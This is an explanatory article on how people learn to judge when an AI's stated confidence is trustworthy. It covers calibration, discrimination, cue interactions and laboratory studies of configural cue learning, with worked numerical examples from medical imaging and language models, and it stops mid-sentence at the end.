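# Can people learn that an AI's confidence is reliable for some cases and not for others?

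## Background: AI confidence as a cue whose worth is learned from outcomes

Many AI systems give an answer along with a number for how likely it is to be right. For example, suppose a doctor in an emergency department orders a chest X-ray for a patient who is short of breath. AI software marks an area on the image, labels it "pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall) and displays "90%" beside it. The doctor has to decide how much weight to give that number. She cannot inspect how the software works, but she has used it for months, and for some earlier patients she later found out whether it had been right.

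Products of this kind are in routine use. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested hospital staff with Lunit Insight CXR, a program that outlines suspicious areas, identifies ten kinds of abnormality and gives a likelihood between 1% and 100%. According to *Impact of AI-assisted CXR analysis in detecting incidental lung nodules*, one hospital has run an earlier version on every chest X-ray since March 2021. The attending physician there gets a second image next to the original, with the location of any abnormality marked if its score is above 15%.

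Doctors often learn the correct diagnosis late, and for some patients they never learn it. Ho and colleagues had a thoracic radiologist with 25 years of experience establish the right answers for their 125 X-rays by reviewing later X-rays, CT scans and patient charts. Emergency doctors seldom get that kind of follow-up. Those studied in *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians* wanted to know what had happened to their patients, and some kept handwritten lists so they could look them up later. They usually could not find out, and what they did learn was mostly about patients who had done badly. For *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*, Tavakoli Taba, Hossain and colleagues (2017) interviewed radiologists who hear biopsy results at weekly or monthly meetings with pathologists and surgeons. These radiologists do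 much of their other reporting without any such check.

### Cues and criteria

In psychology, a cue is a piece of information that a person uses to predict something she cannot observe directly, and the criterion is what she is trying to predict. For a weather forecaster, today's temperature is a cue and tomorrow's weather is the criterion. For the doctor, the software's 90% confidence is a cue. Her criterion could be the patient's disease, but when she is deciding how far to trust the software, the criterion is whether its answer is correct.

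These terms belong to the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. *Brunswik’s Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes cues as a lens between a person and a criterion that the person cannot observe directly. Cue validity is the strength of the relation between a cue and the criterion in the environment, and cue utilization is the strength of the relation between the cue and the person's judgment. A person can therefore rely on a cue more or less than its validity warrants.

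Kenneth Hammond extended the scheme from perception to clinical work in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared their estimates with the patients' results on a standard IQ test. An inkblot score's validity is its correlation with tested IQ, and its utilization is its correlation with a clinician's estimates. If a clinician relies on a score that has little to do with intelligence, its utilization will be higher than its validity.

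Suppose the cue and the criterion have two values each: an AI shows either "high" or "low" confidence, each half of the time, and its answers are either right or wrong. If it is right in 70% of the high cases and 30% of the low ones, it is right half the time overall, and the confidence level shifts that chance up or down by .2. Edgell, Neace and colleagues, in *Salience in Learning in a Probabilistic Environment*, use this shift as the measure of the cue's validity, which ranges from 0 for a cue that gives no information to .5 for one that predicts the outcome perfectly. Utilization is measured on the same scale, so a person who bets on the AI in 60% of the high cases and 40% of the low ones has a utilization of .1. Other researchers, including Castellan (1972) in *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, use a correlation coefficient. In a balanced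 case like this one, the coefficient is exactly twice the validity on the first scale, or .4.

Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should let her utilization of the cue exceed its validity, not just match it. If she bets on the AI in every high-confidence case and against it in every low-confidence one, her utilization is .5 and she is right 70% of the time. If she bets on it in 70% of the high-confidence cases and 30% of the low-confidence ones, her utilization matches the validity and she is right only 58% of the time.

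With several cues that vary by degrees, researchers fit two weighted sums to the data. One predicts the criterion from the cues, and the other predicts the person's judgments from the same cues. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects them:

r = G · Re · Rs + C · √[(1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²)]

Here r is the person's accuracy, measured as the correlation between judgment and criterion. Re is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the criterion, Rs is how consistently the person applies her own weights, and G is how closely her weighted sum agrees with the environment's. C is the correlation between the parts of criterion and judgment that the two sums leave unexplained. A weighted sum gives each cue the same weight in every case. So if a person knows that a cue is worth more in some cases than in others, that knowledge has to appear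 in C, mixed with the effect of any cues the researcher left out. Many experimenters have nevertheless assumed that the last term, which contains C, is zero.

### A learning experiment, trial by trial

The doctor has to learn how often this software is right when it reports 90% confidence. Psychologists study this kind of learning in multiple-cue probability learning experiments, where people predict uncertain outcomes from several cues over many trials and learn from feedback. Little and Lewandowsky (2012), in *Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, distinguish versions with discrete cues, such as a red or green shape, from versions with continuous cues, such as bars of different lengths. The Norwegian psychologist Jan Smedslund published the first study with several cues in 1955, and Hammond in the United States and Björkman and Brehmer in Sweden built research programmes on the method. Holzworth's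 *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (1999) has 315 entries.

In one experiment by Edgell and colleagues, students were told that they would diagnose patients who had each undergone three medical tests and had one of two diseases, X or O. Each patient's test results appeared on the screen as a single figure, which was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and larger or smaller. The experimenters chose these abstract codes so that nobody could draw on medical knowledge. The student pressed a button for X or O, and her answer appeared on the screen, followed 0.3 seconds later by the correct diagnosis. Everything stayed in view for another 1.5 seconds, and the screen then went blank for half a second before the next patient. Each student diagnosed 400 patients.

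Only two of the three tests were informative, and each favoured one disease over the other by .7 to .3. When both pointed to X, the patient had X with probability .9, and when they disagreed, the two diseases were equally likely. The computer shuffled the patients within blocks of 80, each containing exactly the intended proportions. The students knew none of this, although the instructions included a warning that "patients with the same test results may not have the same disease." Castellan told his participants that being right on every trial was virtually impossible. He also told them that their predictions had no influence on what would happen. That is not always true in a hospital, where a doctor's decision can determine whether anyone orders the scan that would show she was wrong.

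In a well-known variant, participants predict the weather instead of a disease. *Paired-Associate and Feedback-Based Weather Prediction Tasks Support Multiple Category Learning Systems* uses four cards with a square, a diamond, a circle and a triangle, which predict sunshine with probabilities .8, .6, .4 and .2. One, two or three cards appear at a time, which makes 14 combinations, and the participant forecasts sun or rain.

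The correct diagnosis at the end of each trial is outcome feedback, meaning that the person learns only the right answer for that case. Castellan notes that it does not include the share of predictions she has got right so far, the validity of each cue, or her own utilization of it. Experimenters can supply any of these as extra feedback. Castellan points out that when they supply outcomes alone, they assume the person can remember enough of her own record to learn from it. The student in the laboratory gets the answer within a second, but the doctor may have to wait a week and by then may have forgotten what number the software gave.

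In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), an AI's confidence takes the place of the symptoms a doctor learns from. In each of 50 trials, the 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's verdict on which of two colours had more dots, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged the verdict "Correct" or "Wrong" and immediately learned whether they were right. The two colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only usable cue. The researchers also fixed the AI's accuracy at 50%, so always trusting it or never trusting it would do no better than chance.

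### What a confidence score amounts to

A confidence score of 90% is a forecast that nine in ten answers with that score are correct, so no single answer can confirm or refute it. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) gives the example of a person or language model whose confidence is 75% over many trials, which is well calibrated if 75% of the answers in those trials are correct. In symbols, a system is calibrated if P(correct | score = s) = s for every score s it gives. The system is overconfident if the share of correct answers is below the score and underconfident if it is above.

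Developers and researchers obtain confidence numbers in different ways. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to give a probability from 0 to 100 with each multiple-choice answer, where 100 meant certainty and 25 meant a blind guess among four options. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) computed confidence from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the successive pieces of text in its answer. Neither method guarantees calibration. In one set of tests in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence between 90 and 100 for nearly all its answers, with an average of 98.5%, but only 83% of the answers in that range were right.

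A doctor who knew this about her software could read "98" as "83". But she would also want the number to help her tell right answers from wrong ones, and a well-calibrated score may not do that. Cacioli illustrates this with two imaginary models. Model A gives 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Model B is right 80% of the time, and gives 95% to its correct answers and 60% to its wrong ones. It is poorly calibrated, with an average gap of 16 percentage points between score and accuracy, but anyone who has noticed the pattern can pick out every error.

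A score's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is called sensitivity or, in older work on forecasting, discrimination or resolution. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is .5 for a score that separates them no better than chance and 1 for perfect separation. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the scores are badly wrong as probabilities. *A clinician’s guide for developing a prediction model* gives the example of a model that ranks two patients correctly but predicts risks of 7% and 1% when their true risks are 70% and 10%.

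Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, state a probability for each, and then attempt them. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, the average stated probability was .617, but the success rate was .103. The model tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it solved (AUROC = .714), although this estimate is rough because there were only nine successes. A mathematician with time for ten problems would therefore have done better to start with the highest-rated ones than to choose at random, but she could not have relied on the probabilities to predict how many would be solved.

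According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), engineers can often repair calibration by mapping the old scores onto new ones, whereas sensitivity usually improves only with changes to the model or its training. A user who learns from outcomes that "98" means 83 is doing the same mapping in her head. This helps her decide which answers to doubt only to the extent that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. With Model A, she could not learn which answers to doubt, however long she used it, unless she found another cue.

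### One number, two kinds of case

So far each score has had a single worth, which the user could in principle learn by counting how often the AI is right at that score. Suppose the doctor has done this and found that when the software shows 90%, it is right about nine times in ten. That is an average over her cases, and it may hide large differences between kinds of X-ray. If four-fifths of her 90% cases came from a kind on which the software is right 95% of the time, and the rest from a kind on which it is right 70% of the time, the average would still be exactly 90%.

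There are practical reasons to expect such differences. The chest X-ray program was trained on 262,445 images, all of adults, and *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* tested it on children. A doctor who used it on a child would see scores in the same format, from 0 to 100, as for an adult. A language model's confidence can also be more reliable for some types of question than for others. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on questions about spatial reasoning and the exact wording of books, and slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there.

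To use such a score well, a person has to learn how its worth depends on something else, such as the patient's age or the type of question. Psychologists call this a cue interaction, or configural information, and have studied since the 1960s whether people learn it. The doctor's task is harder than it looks because she has only unaided experience, meaning that she sees ordinary outcomes but gets no labels, statistics or training to show her where the software fails. Nothing on the screen indicates that she should watch the patient's age rather than the X-ray machine, the patient's position or the hour of the night. If she mostly treats adults, and the score is reliable for them, she may have little reason to suspect that the same 90% could be worth less for a child.

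## What it means for one cue's validity to depend on another variable

In *The Utilization of Configural Indicators in Decision Making*, Edgell, Harbison and colleagues call information configural when the value of one cue affects the validity of another. For example, a patient's age might affect the validity of an AI's confidence score. The first cue may raise or lower the second cue's validity, make it irrelevant or even reverse its meaning.

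They illustrate this with two strains of flu, and the same numbers can describe an AI. Suppose the AI's confidence is either high or low, cases are of type A or type B, and all four combinations are equally common. The table gives the chance that the AI's answer is right for each combination.

| | High confidence | Low confidence | Both levels together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | .9 | .1 | .5 |
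| Type B | .5 | .5 | .5 |
| Both types together | .7 | .3 | .5 |

The AI's confidence level predicts whether it is right very well for type A but not for type B. (Few real systems would be right only one time in ten when unsure, but the symmetry keeps the arithmetic simple.) A user who ignores case type sees only the bottom row, which is the .7/.3 cue from the previous section. If she then checks whether case type matters by counting how often the AI is right for each type, she gets 50% both times and may conclude that case type is irrelevant. A developer who published accuracy separately for A and B would also report 50% for each.

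### Base rate, main effects and interaction

To put a number on the interaction, Edgell and colleagues borrow the linear model from analysis of variance, a statistical method for separating the influences of several factors. It expresses each of the four probabilities as a sum:

p = μ ± α ± β ± γ

Here μ is the base rate, meaning how often the AI is right overall. The main effects α and β are the validities of confidence and case type, each taken alone, and γ is the validity of their combination. The sign of α is plus for high confidence and minus for low, and the sign of β is plus for type A and minus for type B. For γ it is plus for high confidence with type A and for low confidence with type B, and minus for the other two combinations. That gives:

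μ = (.9 + .1 + .5 + .5) / 4 = .5

α = [(.9 + .5) − (.1 + .5)] / 4 = .2

β = [(.9 + .1) − (.5 + .5)] / 4 = 0

γ = [(.9 − .1) − (.5 − .5)] / 4 = .2

Adding the terms reproduces the values in the table. For high confidence and type A, the sum is .5 + .2 + 0 + .2 = .9, and for high confidence and type B, it is .5 + .2 − 0 − .2 = .5.

Within type A, confidence shifts the chance of a right answer up or down by .4, so its validity there is .4. Within type B, its validity is 0. α is the average of these two validities, and γ is half the difference between them. If confidence were equally informative for both types, γ would be 0.

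The same formulas convert a person's responses into utilizations. Suppose a user bets on the AI in 80% of high-confidence and 20% of low-confidence cases of type A, and in 60% and 40% of the corresponding type B cases. Her utilization of confidence is .2, which matches its validity, but her utilization of the interaction is .1, half the interaction's validity.

These formulas hold only if all four combinations are equally common. If type B made up only a tenth of cases at each confidence level, a user who ignored case type would see a .86/.14 cue, even though nothing about type B had changed.

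The table can also be read in the other direction, as showing how confidence changes the meaning of case type: at high confidence type A is the safer one, and at low confidence it is the riskier. Which description to use depends on the question being asked. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) distinguishes the factor whose effect a researcher wants to know from intrinsic factors, such as sex, that define the individuals in the study. It cites a study in which men who drank at least six cups of coffee a week had about a third of the risk of Parkinson's disease of men who drank none, while for women there was no evidence of an effect. According to the paper, a single risk figure for both sexes would be meaningless, and so would asking how coffee changes the effect of being male. Similarly, a doctor reading a confidence score wants to know how reliable it is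 for this patient, so she asks how case type changes the meaning of confidence.

### Weakened, cancelled, reversed or replaced

In the example above, type B cancels the cue. The next table shows that example between two others, all three with the same type A cases. Each pair of numbers gives the chance that the AI is right when its confidence is high and when it is low.

| Effect of type B on the confidence cue | Type A | Type B | Both types together | α | γ |
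|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens it | .9 / .1 | .6 / .4 | .75 / .25 | .25 | .15 |
| Cancels it | .9 / .1 | .5 / .5 | .7 / .3 | .2 | .2 |
| Reverses it | .9 / .1 | .3 / .7 | .6 / .4 | .1 | .3 |

As the interaction gets stronger, the cue looks less useful to someone who ignores case type. If the reversal were complete, with .1/.9 for type B, she would see .5/.5 and might stop looking at the score, even though it would be highly informative to anyone who knew the type.

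A reversed confidence score could arise if software misclassified a harmless feature as a sign of disease. For example, a program might misread a fold of skin as the edge of a collapsed lung. Among X-rays with such a fold, a sharper fold would then raise both the program's confidence and its chance of being wrong.

People use cues as if their meaning could reverse. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968), two stockbrokers rated 128 invented companies, each described by 11 items such as dividend yield and the trend in profit margins. One broker counted a high yield in a company's favour when margins were falling and against it when they were rising. He explained that a large dividend makes up for poor earnings, but that a company with rising margins that pays one is probably not investing enough in growth. This result describes the broker's utilization of yield. Because the companies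 were invented, nobody could check whether yield's validity depends on margins in the same way.

The apparent size of such an effect depends on how it is measured. In this broker's ratings, interactions accounted for 7% of the variance and single items for 72%. But variance is calculated from squared effects, so an effect half as large as another counts for only a quarter as much. When Slovic added up the sizes of the effects without squaring them, interactions made up 27% of the total, and he thought this was the better measure of their psychological importance.

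The second variable can also determine which of two other cues matters. Edgell and colleagues call such a variable a configural indicator. Suppose a second program also reads every X-ray. In type A cases, the first program is right 90% of the time when its confidence is high and 10% when its confidence is low, whether or not the second program agrees. In type B cases, the first program is right 90% of the time when the second program agrees and 10% when it disagrees, regardless of the first program's confidence. The linear model now contains an interaction between case type and confidence and another between case type and agreement, each with a validity of .2.

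Confidence and agreement both look like .7/.3 cues to a user who ignores case type. The first program is right 90% of the time when both are favourable and half the time when they conflict. The figures are the same for the two informative medical tests in the experiment described earlier, where each test contributed a little for every patient. The user could not tell from these figures that in every case one cue is very informative and the other is uninformative. Edgell and colleagues suspect that such arrangements are more common in life than a variable that modifies just one cue. For example, one symptom leads a doctor to ask about a particular second symptom, and a decision tree works the same way.

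### Patterns that resemble an interaction

An AI can be less accurate on one type of case without any interaction between case type and confidence. Suppose 90% of its high-confidence answers and 50% of its low-confidence answers are right for type A, compared with 70% and 30% for type B. Then μ is .6, α is .2, β is .1 and γ is 0. The AI is less accurate on type B, but its confidence is equally informative for both types, because high-confidence answers are right 40 percentage points more often than low-confidence ones in each.

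The displayed confidence could still be misleading. If the program shows "90%" for every high-confidence answer, that score is calibrated for type A but 20 points too high for type B. The user only needs to subtract 20 points whenever the case is type B, and a weighted sum of confidence and case type can represent that correction. A weighted sum cannot represent the earlier table, where the right correction for type B is to subtract 40 points from a high-confidence answer's chance of being correct and add 40 points to a low-confidence answer's chance.

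Curvature is harder to recognise, and it can make the score's validity seem to depend on case type. Confidence scores usually have many levels, and the chance of a right answer need not rise evenly with them. Suppose that chance is the square of the score for both types of case: 25% at a score of .5, 36% at .6, 64% at .8 and 81% at .9. If type B cases mostly score between .5 and .6, and type A cases between .8 and .9, then a .1 increase in the score raises the chance of a right answer by 11 percentage points for B and 17 for A. The increases differ because the two types mostly fall on different parts of the same curve, so knowing the type adds nothing at any given score.

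The statistics blog Data Colada demonstrates the same error in a regression. It simulates an outcome that depends only on the square of one variable, plus noise. A second variable has a correlation of .5 with the first but no effect on the outcome. A standard regression that includes the product of the two variables still shows an interaction, because the product picks up the effect of the omitted square. According to *Interacting With Curves*, the rate of such false positives can reach 100% in realistic situations. A user can avoid this error by comparing cases of different types at the same score. If the two types never share a score, she cannot tell from her records whether the pattern is a curve or an interaction.

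A third confusion comes from measuring validity as a correlation. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) point out that two groups can have the same slope (the change in the outcome for each step in the predictor) but different correlations. Suppose confidence is a .7/.3 cue for both types, so an answer has a .7 chance of being correct when confidence is high and a .3 chance when it is low. If half the type A cases have high confidence, the correlation between confidence and correctness is .4, as before. If nine in ten type B cases have high confidence, the correlation there is only about .25, because confidence varies less, even though the two probabilities are the same as for type A. The shift in probability is therefore the safer measure for deciding how much to trust a particular answer.

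### Interactions that vanish on another scale

Even a real difference in these shifts can disappear when the same probabilities are put on another scale. Suppose an AI is right on 50% of hard questions when its confidence is low and 80% when it is high, and on 80% and 94% of easy questions. High confidence adds 30 points for hard questions and 14 for easy ones, which is an interaction. In odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, the hard questions go from 1 to 4 and the easy ones from 4 to about 16. High confidence multiplies the odds by about four in both groups, so there is no interaction on the log-odds scale, where multiplication becomes addition.

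Equal increases in percentage points can also multiply the odds by different amounts. Increases from 50% to 70% for one type and from 70% to 90% for another are both 20 points, but the first multiplies the odds by 2.3 and the second by 3.9.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem for research on memory. When recall dropped by more percentage points in one condition than in another, psychologists would conclude that forgetting was faster in the first. Loftus objected that this conclusion depends on how the probability of recall relates to the amount of information in memory, which nobody observes. If researchers know only that one rises with the other, they can be sure only of crossover interactions, in which the order of two conditions changes with the level of the other factor. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable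 interactions*, call the others removable, because some change of scale will remove them. They treat a third group, in which one factor has exactly no effect at one level of the other, as borderline because exact equality is so hard to establish from data. They classified only four of 66 significant interactions in one year of a journal on ageing as crossovers.

Checking for a crossover requires comparing confidence levels within each case type and case types at each confidence level. In this section's main example, the first comparison shows no crossover, because the AI is right more often at high confidence for type A and equally often at both levels for type B. The second comparison shows one, because the AI is more likely to be right on type A than type B at high confidence (.9 against .5) but less likely at low confidence (.1 against .5). Since this order changes, no rescaling can remove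 the interaction. If the AI were instead right in 90% of type A cases at high confidence and 50% at low confidence, and in 60% and 40% of type B cases, both orders would stay the same and the interaction would be removable.

An interaction can be real even if a change of scale would remove it. Berrington de González and Cox warn that anyone who accepted only crossovers would overlook important interactions, and they let the choice of scale depend partly on the purpose. Rohrer and Arslan give the example of a simulated company that offers mentoring to reduce quitting. Mentoring lowers the quitting rate from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers. The reduction is far larger for on-site workers in percentage points, but larger for remote workers on the log-odds scale. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible during the study period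 should compare the effects in percentage points.

A doctor deciding whether to overrule an AI is usually in that company's position because she cares about how many wrong diagnoses she avoids, which makes probability the natural scale. But if she combines the AI's verdict with independent evidence of her own, she may do better to think in odds. The rule "high confidence multiplies the odds by four" would then work for both the hard and easy questions above, so she would have no interaction to learn.

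### When knowing the interaction pays

In the first table, suppose the user only has to predict whether the AI is right. If she ignores case type, her best strategy is to predict that the AI is right when its confidence is high and wrong when its confidence is low, which succeeds 70% of the time, as worked out earlier. If she knows about the interaction, she knows that these predictions succeed 90% of the time for type A, while any prediction for type B succeeds half the time. She can then tell which of her predictions are reliable, but she has no reason to change any of them, so her average is still 70%.

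The result would be different if she had to estimate the probability that the AI is right. Always saying 50% would give an average squared error of .25. Using confidence alone would lower it by .04 (α²) to .21, and also using the interaction would lower it by another .04 (γ²) to .17. With a configural indicator, even simple betting improves, from 70% to 90%, because she can then use case type to decide which cue to follow.

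*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of information as the reduction in expected loss that a person could get by using it optimally. Its marginal value is the further reduction it allows beyond what she could achieve with the information she already has. Either value can be zero for one decision and positive for another, even if the probabilities are the same.

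Suppose the user can also diagnose the case herself, with 65% accuracy for every combination of confidence and case type. There are many possible diagnoses, so knowing that the AI is wrong does not reveal the right answer. If she doesn't take case type into account, she should accept the AI's high-confidence answers, which are right 70% of the time, and rely on her own diagnosis when its confidence is low. If she does, she should also rely on her own diagnosis for high-confidence type B cases, where the AI is right only 50% of the time. These are a quarter of all cases, so the 15-point gain on them raises her overall accuracy from 67.5% to 71.25%.

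Case type would be worthless to her on its own, since without the confidence score the AI is right half the time for either type and she should always rely on herself. All its value comes from the combination. How much it is worth depends on how good she is:

| Her own accuracy | Overall accuracy without case type | With case type | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 65% | 67.5% | 71.25% | 3.75 |
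| 70% | 70% | 75% | 5 |
| 80% | 80% | 82.5% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |

A user with 80% accuracy, by contrast, would ignore the AI if she knew only its average record. Learning about case type gives her a reason to accept its high-confidence answers for type A. If there were only two possible diagnoses, a user with 65% accuracy would gain more, 7.5 points, because she could also choose the opposite of the AI's low-confidence answers for type A and be right 90% of the time.

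These gains assume that she judges type B cases as accurately as type A cases. If the blurred images are hard for her too, and she is right in only half of the type B cases, overruling the AI on them achieves nothing. The gains also assume that she judges a case as well after seeing the AI's answer as she would without it. Amin and colleagues analyse people who treat an AI's recommendation as independent of their own information when both draw on the same evidence. These people count the shared evidence twice, so an informative AI can make their decisions worse.

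People can also fall well short of what the information allows. In an experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), an AI's predictions provided about 65% of the total possible information value, while people's decisions provided about 15% without the AI's help and only 30% with it.

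## Whether people learn cue interactions in laboratory tasks

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl suggested that human judges can use information configurally, weighing one cue differently depending on another, and that this might be one reason they could do better than a simple formula. For example, a doctor may know that fever is more alarming in a newborn than in a ten-year-old, but a formula that adds up weighted symptoms gives fever the same weight in every patient. Researchers looked for experts who judged this way, and in 1968 Lewis Goldberg called their work "the search for configural judges". According to Edgell and colleagues, the search had mixed success with real-world experts.

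A weighted sum can closely describe a person's judgments even when she uses interactions. For example, the stockbroker in the previous section had a clear configural rule, but interactions accounted for little of the variance in his ratings. Colin Camerer argued in a 1981 dissertation, listed in Holzworth's bibliography, that researchers had compared experts with formulas on too narrow a range of tasks. When the direction of a cue's relation to the outcome depends on the value of another cue, linear formulas fit the outcomes badly, and an expert who could use the pattern might have a large advantage over them. People in Camerer's experiments did learn these crossover interactions, but they applied them inconsistently, which made their judgments less accurate.

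Experts' judgments cannot show whether people are able to learn interactions, because an expert who uses none may be unable to learn them or may work in a field that has none worth learning. In a learning experiment, the researcher decides which interactions the environment contains and can compare each person's utilization of an interaction with its validity.

### The first learning experiments

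Earlier experimenters had found that people simply add cues together. Berndt Brehmer (1969) suspected that this was because adding was the right answer in the tasks they had set. He gave 40 students tasks with either additive or configural relations between cues and criterion, and found that the students could learn configural relations when the task contained them.

In the same year, Summers, Summers and Karkau had 64 students estimate the age of simulated blood cells from two visible features. Depending on the group, the features combined linearly, multiplicatively or exponentially. Holzworth reports that the students tended to begin with a linear rule whatever the true rule was, but over 640 trials their estimates generally came to match the relationship in their own task most closely.

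A multiplicative rule is only a removable interaction, in the sense explained earlier. Edgell and Castellan (1973) ran a harder test using cues with only two values each. In three experiments with 198 students, they found that people could learn to use a combination of two cues when one or both were also informative alone, and even when neither was. In that last case, someone who counted outcomes separately for each cue would find that neither cue predicted the outcome.

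Edgell reanalysed these data in 1978 with the linear model described earlier. The students had used the interaction in the correct direction, and how much they used it made no difference to their use of the single cues. In a further experiment, 145 students used both single cues and patterns. This ruled out one simple explanation, that people just memorise the usual outcome for every complete pattern.

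An interaction can be almost as easy to learn as a single cue if it is the only thing to learn. Warren Thorngate (1973) asked people to predict whether strangers would answer yes or no to a question, given each stranger's sex and marital status. When the answers depended only on the interaction between the two, people learned it almost as fast as others learned the effect of a single trait. When a single trait and the interaction both mattered, people learned the interaction more slowly. An AI's confidence usually predicts its accuracy to some extent, so its users are in the second situation, where the interaction is harder to learn.

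### Weaker use, with exceptions

Later experiments from Edgell's laboratory at the University of Louisville measured the disadvantage. Edgell and colleagues report in a summary of this work that people give an interaction less weight than an equally valid single cue, and that the weight falls further as the environment becomes more complex. Edgell's 1980 study, with 176 students and three cues, shows the effect of complexity. The students used both two-cue and three-cue patterns, but they made more use of two-cue patterns and of patterns containing a cue that was informative on its own.

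Barbara Mellers (1980) found a similar delay with numerical cues. Her 94 students learned an additive, linear rule much sooner than other rules, although their judgments eventually showed the properties of those rules too. In an experiment by Stockburger and Erickson (1974), one group could predict the outcome from single cues, combinations of cues or the entire pattern of four cues, while another group could predict it only from the entire pattern. The first group did better and seems to have relied mainly on the single best cue, or perhaps on the best two together.

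One of Brehmer's later experiments resembles the problem of a doctor who uses the same software on adults and children. In 1973, Brehmer had 96 high school students learn two single-cue tasks at the same time. They learned to respond differently in the two tasks, but the difference was smaller than when students learned the same tasks one at a time. According to Holzworth's summary, a low-validity cue interfered with learning a high-validity one more than the other way around. If this carries over to the doctor, the children's misleading scores would make her trust the adults' scores too little, and she would still trust the children's scores too much.

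Some configural rules are no harder to learn than additive ones. Kent Norman (1974) had 40 students produce a movement whose length was a weighted average of two earlier movements. Some students had to give more weight to the longer movement, or to the shorter one. These rules are configural because a movement's weight depends on how it compares with the other. Other students had to give more weight to the first movement, or to the second, whatever their lengths. Students learned the configural rules slightly faster. Kyunghee Koh (1993) found that students learned to multiply two cues more easily than to add them, in experiments with 15 students in all. In both studies, the easier rule may have been the one that came to mind more readily.

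People can also see interactions that don't exist. In an experiment by Robert Meyer (1987), people learning to judge the quality of unfamiliar products used configural rules even when the true rule was additive. Camerer's participants inferred many of their interactions from the names of the cues and from chance variation in the cases they saw. So a user who believes an AI is unreliable for one kind of case may have learned this from the outcomes or may have already assumed it.

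### A cue that shows which other cue to follow

The most detailed numbers come from experiments on configural indicators, which are cues that show which of two other cues is relevant. Edgell and colleagues expected people to use interactions more in this arrangement than when one cue modifies only one other. They expected this even though the arrangement is more complex, because they think it is more common in life.

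In the main experiment, 181 students diagnosed 400 patients each, with the same equipment and timing as in the disease X and O experiment described earlier. The two diseases were now strains of flu, and the symptoms were again the colour, shape and size of a single figure. For one group, size was the indicator of whether colour or shape was useful. At one size, colour predicted the strain with probabilities of .9 and .1 and shape was useless. At the other size, shape predicted the strain with those probabilities and colour was useless. Two control groups saw the same figures. In one, size changed only the validity of colour, and shape was always irrelevant. In the other, the roles of colour and shape were swapped.

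Every single cue and every interaction that mattered had a validity of .2. The researchers calculated utilization from the last 80 patients, by which time learning had levelled off. A utilization of .2 would therefore have matched the environment, and these were the averages:

| Environment | Colour | Shape | Size with colour | Size with shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size shows which cue is relevant | .16 | .16 | .11 | .11 |
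| Size changes only colour's validity | .21 | – | .04 | – |
| Size changes only shape's validity | – | .11 | – | .07 |

The students used the interactions more when size was an indicator, as the researchers had predicted. But all three groups used interactions less than they used single cues.

We can calculate how much the students relied on a cue at each size by taking the cue's utilization plus or minus the interaction's. With size as an indicator, their utilization of colour was .27 when colour was informative and .05 when it was useless. The first control group hardly made this distinction, at .25 and .17. Its members had seen about 200 patients for whom colour predicted nothing, yet it still influenced their diagnoses. The second control group did rather better with shape, at .18 when it was informative and .04 when it was useless.

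These averages could hide large differences between people. If one student in five had learned the interaction fully, with a utilization of .2, and the other four had not noticed it, the average would be .04, the same as if all five had learned it a little. The difference would matter in a hospital, because in the first case most of the doctors would treat misleading confidence scores exactly like reliable ones.

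Size might have been unusually well suited to being the indicator, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 407 students and used each of the three features as the indicator. The table shows the students' utilization of each interaction.

| Interaction | Modifying cue is an indicator | Modifying cue affects one cue only |
|---|---|---|
| Colour modifies shape | .13 | .07 |
| Colour modifies size | .10 | .06 |
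| Shape modifies colour | .15 | .09 |
| Shape modifies size | .11 | .05 |
| Size modifies colour | .12 | .05 |
| Size modifies shape | .12 | .09 |

All six differences were in the predicted direction. Five were statistically significant, and the researchers attributed the exception, size with shape, to the smaller number of students in those groups. The students again used each single cue more than the interaction that included it. The advantage of having an indicator was specific to interactions, whose average use was .12 with an indicator and .07 without one. Average use of the single cues was almost the same in both conditions, at about .17 and .16.

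### Familiar structure or better reward

Edgell and colleagues take these results as support for their view that indicators are a familiar structure. But the students in the control groups may have learned less about the interaction because they had less to gain from it. As the previous section showed, knowing the interaction raises the best possible score to 90% with an indicator but leaves it at 70% when one cue cancels another.

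This explanation needs some care, because the students were far from being the best possible predictors. When all patterns are equally common, a person's expected accuracy follows from her utilizations:

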